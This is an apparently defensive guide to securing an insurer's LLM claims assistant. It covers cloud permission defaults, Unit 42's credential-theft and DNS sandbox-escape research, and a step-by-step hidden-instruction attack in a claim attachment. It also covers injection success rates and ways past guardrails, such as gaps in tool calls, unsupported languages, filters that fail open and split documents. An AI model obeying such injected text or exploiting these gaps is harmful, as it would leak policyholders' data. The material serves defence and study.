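| Identity and keys | Short-term keys last up to 12 hours, long-term keys until a date the customer sets. AWS, July 14, 2026 | Keys give full access unless the customer switches them off. Microsoft, January 6, 2026, and Microsoft, April 18, 2026 | Agents can run under a Google-managed account with default permissions or under the customer's own. Google Cloud, July 26, 2026 |
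| Private route to the service | Optional; the default endpoint policy allows full access. AWS, July 5, 2026. Agents have a public address by default. AWS, undated | Optional; the customer creates the endpoints and disables public access. Microsoft, June 7, 2026 | Customers can define private paths for agents. Google Cloud, June 2, 2026 |
| Outbound traffic | The code interpreter has sandbox, public and VPC modes. AWS, May 27, 2026 | Optional managed network. Microsoft, May 31, 2026 | VPC Service Controls support most agent services, but not Example Store. Google Cloud, September 7, 2026 |
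| Organisation-wide rules | All models are on by default. AWS, July 28, 2026. A policy can allow only approved ones. AWS, October 22, 2025 | Policies can disable keys and public access. Microsoft, March 19, 2026 | Organisation policies can restrict how teams configure resources. Google Cloud, undated |

Some protections are on by default. AgentCore authenticates callers even in its most open configuration, and AWS gives the built-in version of its code interpreter the most restrictive settings. But if an insurer accepted every default on Bedrock and AgentCore, its agent would have a public address and its account could call nearly any model in the catalogue.

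### Isolation between customers

The provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another. AgentCore starts a separate small virtual machine for each session, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that Google runs each deployed agent in its own Google-managed project. This isolation should stop one customer's code from reading another's files, but it doesn't limit what an agent may read in its own customer's account, where Unit 42 found most of the problems.

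### The default account on Vertex AI

Unit 42 built a malicious agent and deployed it on Vertex AI in its own Google Cloud project. Whenever someone called the agent, its tool requested the credentials of the account the agent ran under and returned them to the caller. This was the default account managed by Google, and its permissions allowed Unit 42 to list and read every storage bucket in the project. If the insurer had deployed its assistant this way and kept payroll files in the same project, an attacker who took over the assistant's code could have read those files too, even though none of the assistant's tools dealt with payroll.

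The same credentials gave access to restricted repositories where Google keeps the software that runs the service. Unit 42 could download this software, but Google said the team could not have altered the versions in production. Unit 42 also found that the agent's access token covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive in principle, but using those services would have required further permissions, which Google does not grant by default.

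Google responded mainly by revising its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses and by recommending that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. In July 2026 Google's documentation still offered the Google-managed account as an option, with a role that grants default permissions, so customers still have to choose the safer account themselves.

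Unit 42 reports only its own test, which started with a deliberately malicious agent, although the title of the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), dated March 31, suggests an attack on real customers. The test therefore shows how far a compromised agent could reach, but gives little evidence of how easily an outsider could compromise a benign one. XM Cyber, another security company, demonstrated a different attack, in which someone with minimal permissions could take over highly privileged Google-managed accounts through Vertex AI's agent service and through Ray on Vertex AI. At the insurer, the attacker might be someone using a password that a junior employee had given away.

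### The sandbox in AgentCore

AWS originally described the code interpreter's sandbox mode as completely isolated, with no external access. Unit 42 found that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still allowed lookups through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup can reach an outside server, and Unit 42 used one to send a test message out of the sandbox. The team concluded that replies to these lookups could carry instructions back in.

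In tests by a separate team from the security company BeyondTrust, text in a file influenced the code that the agent wrote, and that code then received outside commands through DNS. The researchers listed storage buckets and extracted whole files while the environment still showed network access as off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

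Unit 42 also found a weakness in the part of AgentCore that runs the agent. Programs there get their credentials from an internal address, which answered simple requests without requiring a session token. A common web flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address they choose could therefore have exposed the agent's credentials.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on November 17, 2025. On February 14, 2026, AWS began requiring session tokens for newly deployed agents and let customers switch off the older method on existing ones. It presented the DNS lookups as a feature to document, and recommended VPC mode with a DNS firewall to customers who needed complete isolation. AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* now describes the console option as providing only "limited external network access".

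On April 26, 2026, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala tested all three modes in AWS's Frankfurt region. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, he reports that sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names and could connect only to S3, Amazon's storage service. To his surprise, outside lookups still worked in VPC mode even though his VPC had no internet connection, because AWS's default DNS service answers them for any VPC. They failed when he ran the same code again after adding a firewall that allowed lookups only of Amazon's own names.

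Gebala's before-and-after test is good but small. He used one account for about six hours and did not try to send data out through DNS. He also pointed out a possible gap in the tightened sandbox, which he did not test. If the interpreter's role had permission to write to an attacker's S3 bucket, stolen data could leave that way. Only narrower permissions would prevent this, and sandboxes may lack them in practice, because Unit 42 says customers often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful roles that they would never attach to one with internet access.

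AWS's automated compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails a custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode and passes one in VPC mode, whether or not the VPC has a DNS firewall. On Gebala's measurements, it would fail the sandbox, where outside lookups had stopped working, and pass an unfiltered VPC, where they still worked. The rule still has some use because VPC mode lets the customer add controls that the sandbox doesn't offer, but a pass doesn't show that those controls are in place.

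Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* also examines identities on AgentCore and describes broad permissions that it calls "Agent God Mode". An attacker could use weak defaults to move from one agent to others in the same AWS account and take data from other services. If the insurer ran a small internal test agent beside the claims assistant, the test agent's permissions would need to be set as carefully as the assistant's.

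### Settings for the claims assistant

Suppose that the insurer runs the assistant's orchestration code on AgentCore, in the fourth and strictest of AWS's network arrangements. In words, its settings would be:

- **Identity:** the assistant has a role that no other program uses. The role may call one model, search the document index, read the claims database and send email from one address. It uses temporary credentials, and an organisation-wide policy forbids Bedrock API keys.
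- **Permitted model:** the same organisation-wide approach denies every model except the one the insurer has tested, including models that AWS adds later.
- **Network route:** policyholders reach the chat page over the internet. The server behind that page calls the assistant through a private endpoint, and the assistant refuses calls from anywhere else. It reaches Bedrock, the database, storage and logs through private connections, and the policy on the Bedrock endpoint names both its role and its model.
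- **Allowed outside addresses:** none. The VPC has no internet connection, and a DNS firewall resolves only the names of the AWS services that the assistant needs. Email leaves through a mail service that the assistant reaches privately.

Running AgentCore in a VPC takes more work than using public mode, because it needs private endpoints to fetch its software and write its logs. A missing rule can break the whole application. In Gebala's VPC test, the first three calls timed out because one of his firewall settings blocked the interpreter from reaching AWS's endpoints. Problems like this may explain why some teams go back to public mode and stay there.

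Suppose the model follows instructions hidden in the plumber's report. The assistant can't post the claim file to an outside website, because there is no network route to it, and it can't fetch payroll records, because its role can't read them. But these controls don't stop it from emailing the claim file to the attacker, since it is allowed to read claims and send email. Stopping that requires a limit on the email tool itself, such as a rule that it may send only to the address on the policyholder's account.

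## How prompt injection works

The insurer chose its settings in case a sentence in a plumber's report changes what the assistant does. Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) doesn't always involve an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's definition can also include a legitimate user's input.

### Why there is no parameterised query for prompts

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. Early web applications often built queries in SQL, the language most databases use, by pasting a visitor's text into a command. Suppose the insurer's staff search for claims by surname, and the code pastes each name between single quotation marks. A search for O'Brien fails because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same mistake, in what is called SQL injection, by typing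 an apostrophe and then a command of their own.

The remedy is a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so no character in the name can change that structure.

Here is a parameterised query with a prompt template below it:

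```
SELECT amount FROM claims WHERE surname = ?

Explain the decision on this claim, using this report: [report]
```

The database query and the prompt both have a slot for outside text, but the database always keeps the surname separate from the command. In the prompt, the orchestration code replaces the slot with the plumber's words, and the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words that it processes as numbers. Many model services accept instructions and user messages in separate fields and put special marker tokens between them. The model has learned from training examples how to treat those markers, but nothing enforces the separation. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry acknowledges that prompts have no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

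Such an equivalent would be hard to build. A database can store "O'Brien" without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a plumber's report to explain the findings, so the report has to affect the answer. Some documents also contain instructions that the insurer wants the model to follow. For example, a handling guide may say that every explanation of a reduced payment must mention the right to appeal. A model that ignored all instructions in documents would leave this out. The model therefore has to judge which instructions it should follow, and it can make mistakes.

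### How the instruction reaches the model

In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. A policyholder might tell the assistant to ignore the insurer's rules and confirm full payment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injection as an attempt to use third-party content to redirect an agent beyond what its user asked for.

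The difference matters because in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. The policyholder asks an innocent question, and the assistant acts for somebody else with access that the policyholder's session gave it. Any text the model reads can carry the instruction, including a web page, a database record or the reply from an MCP server. These attacks are also cheap to repeat. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single instruction in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick targets. (EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the section on output describes, began with an email.)

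An injected instruction can also arrive in an image or a recording. A model that accepts photographs converts them into the same kind of numerical input as words, so it can read a note on the floor in an insurance claim photo of a flooded kitchen. It may also read lettering too faint for a claims handler to notice. A recorded phone call could carry a spoken instruction. A filter that checks only the typed message would miss instructions in images and audio.

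An injection can outlast the conversation it arrived in, and Invicti (2026) lists persistence in memory among the additions to LLM01. Suppose the insurer lets the assistant save notes about each policyholder for later conversations. The assistant reads the plumber's report and saves a note that repeats the hidden instruction as though it were a fact about the customer. A month later, the report is no longer in the context window, but the note is. The note now looks like the insurer's own record, and deleting the report would not remove it.

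*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes a more deliberate version. The attacker encodes the instruction so that input filters are less likely to recognise it, and makes it take effect only when a later condition is met. The instruction can then sit unused in a memory store or document index for several sessions. The paper reports tests on platforms including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and calls the threat practical and immediate. The tests show that the method worked on the systems of mid-2025, but not how often it would work now.

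### Injection and jailbreaking

OpenAI uses "jailbreak" for prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, though people often use the word for any trick played on a model. In OpenAI's sense, a jailbreak bypasses limits that the model's developer set for everyone, such as those on weapons advice, whereas a prompt injection subverts the purpose of a particular application or the wishes of its user. The action that results from an injection may be ordinary. Models aren't generally trained to refuse to send emails, for example, and emailing a claim file is harmful only when it goes to the wrong person.

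Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap, since a user might inject an instruction into the claims assistant to get forbidden content out of it. But a model that gets better at resisting one may not get better at resisting the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. But when tested as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An insurer that reads only a model's jailbreak scores, or only its injection scores, could easily misjudge its resistance to the other kind of attack.

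### A hidden instruction in a claim attachment

The attack through the plumber's report would go roughly like this:

1. Someone adds a paragraph to the report in white letters on a white page. It addresses whatever AI system reads it and asks for a copy of the claim file, to go to an address that resembles a loss adjuster's.
2. The insurer's indexing program extracts the text. It discards the colour, so the hidden paragraph becomes as legible as the rest. The program then splits the report into passages and computes an embedding for each.
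3. The policyholder asks why the insurer cut the claim. The index returns the passage with the hidden paragraph if its embedding is close enough to the question's. The attacker can improve the odds by surrounding the paragraph with sentences about water damage and repair costs.
4. The orchestration code puts the passage in the context window with the insurer's instructions and the question.
5. The model should now explain the decision. If the attack works, its reply instead names the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the claim details as the body.
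6. The orchestration code receives a correctly formed request for a tool that the assistant may use, and sends the email.
7. The model then answers the policyholder's question, perhaps quite accurately.

The attacker needs no account with the insurer and doesn't have to be online when the email goes out. But the attack can fail well before the model could follow the injected instructions. The indexing program may cut the paragraph in half, or the search may rank other passages higher. Published success rates mostly concern the fifth step. Anthropic chose environments for its browser tests in which the attack always reaches the model, so an attacker who has to get a document through a real search index would succeed less often, other things being equal.

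### How often attacks succeed

The best recent figures come from red teaming, in which people or programs with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming competitions and turns the results into a benchmark. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers to build the version that Anthropic uses. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use, and tried to make models leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark includes 1,130 of their attacks that transferred well between models.

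Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. After 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic, and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison and its own models came out ahead. However, it tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some.

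OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks from the competitions of early 2026. With safeguards on, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Sol's score also differed between the two sets, at 20.0% on the smaller one and 27.0% on this one. The drop from Sol to Astra is better evidence because both models faced the same attacks.

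All these attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic, citing *The attacker moves second* by Nasr and colleagues (2025), warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against a new one. Anthropic therefore also runs adaptive tests, in which the attacker refines its attacks in response to the models' behaviour. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking.

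| Setting | Scenarios and attempts at each | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40, with 200 attempts | 7.03% (23) | 0.45% (8) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts | 7.14% (7) | 0.82% (4) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser use | 129, with 10 attempts | 31.5% (81) | 29.7% (71) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

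The safeguards are filters outside the main model, which the next section deals with.

The results vary a lot by setting. Prompt injection succeeded slightly less often against Mythos 5 than against Opus 5 in coding, but about eight times as often in a browser. A customer who chose Mythos 5 for its coding score would have badly underestimated the risk of having it read web pages. The claims assistant neither writes code nor browses the web, so none of these results measures its risk.

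Success is also very uneven between scenarios. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.56% and n = 200, this gives about 67%, so the attacker should have broken about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, but it broke only 13. The attempts are evidently not independent, and the average rate combines scenarios that resisted every attempt with others that were much weaker. In the browser test, all the successes against Opus 5 came from 11 scenarios, where the attack worked more than 40% of the time. An insurer therefore can't tell from a low average rate whether its own application is as vulnerable as those 11.

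An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the application they are attacking, and repeated failures may expose them. The insurer's attacker may know more than most, though, since anyone can buy a policy and chat with the assistant. The coding test was also easier on the model in one respect, because Anthropic used an attacker trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might do better. Earlier system cards also included a contest in which people attacked the newest model live, but Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

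The zero in the table led the technology news site The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result holds only with the safeguards on, and 129 scenarios is a fairly small sample. If attackers could break 2.3% of all comparable scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable one about one time in twenty.

Even so, the improvement is large. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most resistant models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, while the rate for rival models reached 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding test, but that attacks through a graphical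 interface succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and 57.1% even with safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since retired several older tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims a further gain over Opus 5.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Much of this improvement probably comes from training. Developers teach a model an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the model's developer and the application rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a document or tool result. They give the model inputs with conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The model then treats the plumber's report as information, even if the report contains orders.

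OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write injections, and trains the model to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. Without the second requirement, a model could get a perfect score by refusing to read documents at all. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of its previous level. Astra scored 99.99% on conflicts between a user's instructions and higher-ranked ones.

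OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and these tests, so the scores may partly reflect training on its style of attack. Results can also depend heavily on the test's set-up. In another test in the same document, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board full of instructions to behave improperly, such as by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted about 97% of single attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, while Astra never followed them.

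The software company Red Hat is more sceptical. Its *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes research in which an instruction hierarchy improved results by 10% to 63% over an untrained baseline, depending on the benchmark, but succeeded only about 95% of the time at best and 72% at worst. Red Hat considers even one failure in 20 unreliable. Astra's scores suggest that those figures are out of date, although the tests differ.

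Another of its objections still holds. The model's developer fixes the ranking during training, but the people who build the application know which data deserves trust. The insurer trusts its handling guides but not letters from strangers, yet both reach the model as retrieved documents, so a general ranking by source would rank them equally.

Researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model's input. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) teaches a model to distinguish four kinds of text: system instructions, user instructions, data and output. Red Hat puts its gain at a modest 15% to 18%. Architectural Separation of Instructions and Data (ASIDE) has the application mark which text is data. The model applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of those tokens, so the word "send" has one numerical form in an instruction and another in data. This is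 closer to a parameterised query, because the application decides which text is data and an attacker can't change that by writing different words. But ASIDE requires extra training, which a customer of a managed model usually can't carry out, and Red Hat says the technique isn't yet perfect. The model still processes the rotated tokens in the same calculation as the instructions, and has only learned to treat them differently.

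### A lower rate and OWASP's assumption

A parameterised query fixes the structure of a command, so repeated attempts to change it don't improve an attacker's chances. Training only makes the wrong response less likely, so the number of attempts still matters. Suppose the insurer's model fails against 0.2% of well-made attacks, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, and criminals send 1,000 such documents in a year. The insurer should expect about two successful attacks. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%. Most real attacks are probably cruder than those chosen for a benchmark, but a persistent attacker can also reuse the ones that work.

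OWASP recommends relying on containment because it assumes the model will eventually be fooled, Help Net Security reports. Model developers do not really dispute this. When Anthropic released a browser extension with Opus 4.5, it said that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

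OWASP's position is sound advice for an insurer designing an application, but it understates how much model developers' efforts have paid off. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack was about 15 times as likely to work against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Given the same permissions and hostile letters, the insurer could leak 15 claim files with GPT-5.6 Sol and one with Opus 5, so the choice of model is itself a useful safeguard.

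How far the insurer can rely on a low attack success rate depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If the assistant could only explain decisions to the policyholder who asked, a rare wrong explanation might be tolerable, because staff could correct it. If it could change the bank account for a payment, a single successful attack might send the whole settlement to a thief, and a success rate of 0.2% would be a poor reason to let it make such changes unsupervised.

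## Filters that screen prompts and responses

Choosing a more resistant model lowers the chance that a hidden instruction works, and a guardrail can lower it further. A guardrail is a filter outside the main model that checks prompts or responses and can block or change them. The insurer can add one without retraining anything and keep it after switching models.

Some guardrails are simple rules, such as Bedrock's word filter, which blocks exact words and phrases that the customer lists. But people can word a prompt attack in too many ways to list, so the filters for these attacks are classifiers that sort prompts into categories such as "attack" and "harmless". AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes Bedrock filters for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data, and one that compares an answer with its source documents.

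### How a guardrail reaches a decision

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when an application names a guardrail in its call to the model:

1. Bedrock runs the customer's chosen filters on the input, all at once to save time.
2. If a filter blocks the input, Bedrock returns a message that the customer wrote in advance and discards any work by the model.
3. Otherwise, Bedrock runs the filters on the model's response.
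4. Bedrock then returns the response unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the prepared message.

If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer pays only for that check, but if it blocks a response, the customer also pays for running the model and for the second check.

The classifier rates its confidence that the text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The customer sets a filter strength, which determines the confidence level at which Bedrock blocks text. The names are easy to misread because a stronger filter blocks at lower confidence. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to Low blocks only text that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence. Medium also blocks medium-confidence text, and High blocks low-confidence text as well.

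A stronger setting catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent messages. For example, it might block a policyholder who writes "Ignore my last message, I gave you the wrong claim number" because the wording looks a little like an attack.

Bedrock also has a service that only returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the customer chooses the threshold and the response. The insurer could, for example, block anything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a claims handler. It could also set a lower threshold for sending an email than for answering a question about opening hours.

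AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters. The updates help against new attacks, but a threshold the insurer tuned in March may give different results in June, even if nobody has changed it. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

### Timeouts and streamed answers

If a filter doesn't respond in time, the application must either refuse the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open). Redpanda's AI gateway, which can run Bedrock's filters, fails closed. With Bedrock's report-only service, the insurer's own code determines which happens, and the programmer may have chosen one without realizing it.

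If a filter fails open, an attacker who can slow it down can get past it. Red Hat lists circular logic puzzles that tie up a guardrail among the known ways around one. If the filter fails closed, the same attack causes an outage, which is usually less harmful than a bypass when the assistant can email claim files.

Streaming, in which the user sees an answer as the model writes it, creates a similar choice. By default, Bedrock holds each piece of the answer until the filters have checked it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the faster asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and checks it in the background, so the policyholder may already have read an unsuitable sentence when Bedrock stops the rest. This mode also can't mask personal data.

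A gateway that checks each piece of a streamed response before sending it can't recall earlier pieces. If only the second half of a sentence looks harmful, the user still keeps the first half. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), agents built with Amazon Bedrock Agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, which is eight or nine English words. A longer interval means fewer checks, but the user waits longer for each piece.

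### Which text the filter checks

A guardrail can't detect an attack in text it never receives, and developers can easily leave text out. With Bedrock's InvokeModel interface, the developer must put tags around the user's words. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the prompt-attack filter does not run without these tags, although the other filters then check the whole prompt.

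AWS requires developers to tag user input because their own instructions often resemble an attack. A bank's developer might write "You are a banking assistant" as a normal instruction, but a customer who types "You are a chemistry expert" may be trying to replace it. A classifier that received both without tags might block the bank's own instructions.

The tags end in a suffix that the developer chooses, and AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a user who discovered it could type the closing tag and put an attack after it, where the filter would skip it because it lies outside the tags.

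Bedrock's newer Converse interface checks the whole message unless the developer marks part of it, in which case the prompt-attack filter generally checks only the marked text. AWS suggests leaving search results from trusted sources out of the check to save money and time. The insurer shouldn't do this for its document index, because the index contains the plumber's report as well as the handling guides.

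Tool use is a larger gap in the filters' coverage. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that a guardrail attached to the model call does not evaluate tool descriptions, the arguments the model writes for a tool, or the results a tool returns. Microsoft's guardrails can check an agent's tool calls and tool responses, but Microsoft labels both checkpoints as previews.

The table applies this documentation to the claims assistant.

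| Text | Bedrock guardrail on a Converse call | Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| The policyholder's question | Checked | Checked for user attacks |
| Passages from the document index | Checked if they are in the message and the insurer has not restricted the check to other text | Checked for document attacks |
| Descriptions of the two tools | Not checked | No checkpoint listed |
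| The claim record from the database | Not checked | Checked for document attacks, for agents only and in preview |
| The email's recipient and text | Not checked | Not checked by Prompt Shields; other filters can use the preview checkpoint for tool calls |
| The final answer | Checked, but not for prompt attacks | Not checked by Prompt Shields; other filters can check it |

Even with every Bedrock filter on at full strength, the insurer could still send an unscreened email, and it would miss any instruction a claimant had put in the damage description in the database record.

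### Adding checks around tools

AWS offers several ways to close this gap. The insurer's code can call the report-only service before and after each tool runs. According to AWS's *Concepts*, that service accepts only text, so it would miss an instruction in a photograph of the flooded kitchen. The insurer can set Bedrock's ordinary prompt-attack filter to examine images.

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides sample code for agents built with Strands, AWS's agent toolkit. The code checks the user's message before the agent starts, the arguments before each tool runs, and the result before the model reads it. If the arguments fail the check, the code cancels the tool call.

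The sample needs changes before the insurer can rely on it against prompt injection. It submits tool results as output, so Bedrock applies only its output filters to them. Redpanda says that Bedrock's prompt-attack detection evaluates only input. If so, the sample would check a returned web page for insults and personal data but miss an instruction hidden in it. Submitting tool results as input should fix this. The sample also checks only plain-text arguments, so it would skip a list of email recipients.

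Since June 2026, customers can also put the filters in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says the gateway can screen a tool's inputs and outputs. Because the check runs outside the agent's code, an agent that has followed a hostile instruction can't skip it for any tool it reaches through the gateway. The feature launched in five regions, two of them in Europe (London and Stockholm).

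### Prompt Shields and Spotlighting

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for prompt attacks, has separate detectors for user prompts and documents. The user prompt detector covers attempts to change the rules, invented conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. The document detector covers instructions in third-party material, including orders to steal data, commit fraud or block a function. This division suits the claims assistant because its most dangerous text comes from people who never use the chat page. AWS defines the attacks its filter detects as "user prompts", so the insurer should test that filter on documents before relying on it to screen them.

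The customer must configure the shields, choose the checkpoints and assign the guardrail to a model or agent. Each shield can either block an attack or only annotate it. If the shield only annotates, Microsoft returns a result that marks the attack as detected but not filtered, and the text still goes to the model. If an insurer chose annotation for a trial and forgot to change it, attacks would continue to be recorded but not blocked.

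Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the main model by converting documents into base-64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 common characters. The model can still decode the plumber's report, but it is less likely to confuse the report with the insurer's instructions or the policyholder's question because the encoded text looks so different. Bedrock's tags instead identify the text that the filter should check, and don't mark it as untrusted for the model.

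Spotlighting is off by default, still in preview, and available only through Microsoft's Chat Completions interface. It encodes documents in base-64, which uses four characters for every three bytes and so makes them about a third longer. The encoded documents also use more tokens, which raises the cost and can push a large document over the input limit. Sometimes the model mentions the encoding in its answer, which can confuse users. The model still has to decode a document to use it, including any instructions hidden inside, so spotlighting, like training, only makes the model less likely to follow them.

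### Model Armor

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, a screening service that customers can put in front of Gemini or another model. In the design Google introduced in 2025, the customer creates a template that lists the filters to run. These cover prompt injection and jailbreaking, harmful content, sensitive data and malicious links. For the attack and harmful-content filters, the customer also sets the minimum confidence level for reporting a match.

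The application sends Model Armor a prompt or response and receives a screening result. An insurer that calls the service from its own code can also submit retrieved passages and tool results, but it has to write the code for that step. Administrators can set minimum filters for a whole project or organisation, which prevents a team from creating a template with no filters switched on.

### Long documents and unsupported languages

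Applications that call Prompt Shields directly can submit a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling up to 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. Five documents of equal size could each be about a page long. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, confirms the 10,000-character limit and says that longer prompts fail unless the application splits them.

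A surveyor's report of 40,000 characters would therefore need at least four requests. If a cut split a hidden instruction, each half might look harmless. The insurer can reduce this risk by making the pieces overlap, though this takes a few more requests.

The main model may also handle languages that the filter doesn't. Microsoft says it specifically trained and tested its filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They may work less well in other languages.

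Bedrock offers its text filters in two tiers. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier's prompt attack filter supports more than 70 languages, but AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that AWS has tuned it for only 17 of them and has only tested it in the rest. Support also differs between filters in the same tier. Somali, for example, is listed for forbidden topics but not for prompt attacks.

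AWS calls guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages. An attacker can choose the language, so even an insurer whose customers all write in English has to consider this weakness. The insurer could reject documents in unsupported languages or have staff read them first, though that would delay some honest claimants.

Unlike the Classic tier, the Standard tier also detects attempts to extract the hidden instructions. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* notes that the Standard tier uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may process the text in another of its regions. The insurer would have to check that its rules on where customer data may go allow this.

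### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an application receives one million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate requests. These rates are invented, but they would look good to a prospective customer.

The filter catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900 requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

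95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or about one in 106. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the day's work would take 168 hours, enough to occupy 21 people for eight hours each. If the filter blocked automatically instead, nearly 10,000 legitimate requests would fail every day.

The problem is that attacks are rare, and catching more of them hardly helps. Even if a filter caught all 100 attacks, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

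Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. The question about the flooded kitchen involves at least six pieces of text that could carry an attack: the question, four passages and a database record. If each check independently had a 1% false-alarm rate, about 6% of ordinary questions like this one would trigger at least one alarm.

The insurer can avoid some of this by checking documents before indexing them. Each letter then needs only one check, instead of one every time the search returns it, and a false alarm delays a letter without interrupting a customer. The insurer would still need to check questions and tool results as they arise.

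### Why repeated attempts change the odds

The five missed attacks matter because an attacker can try again. If every attempt independently had a 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

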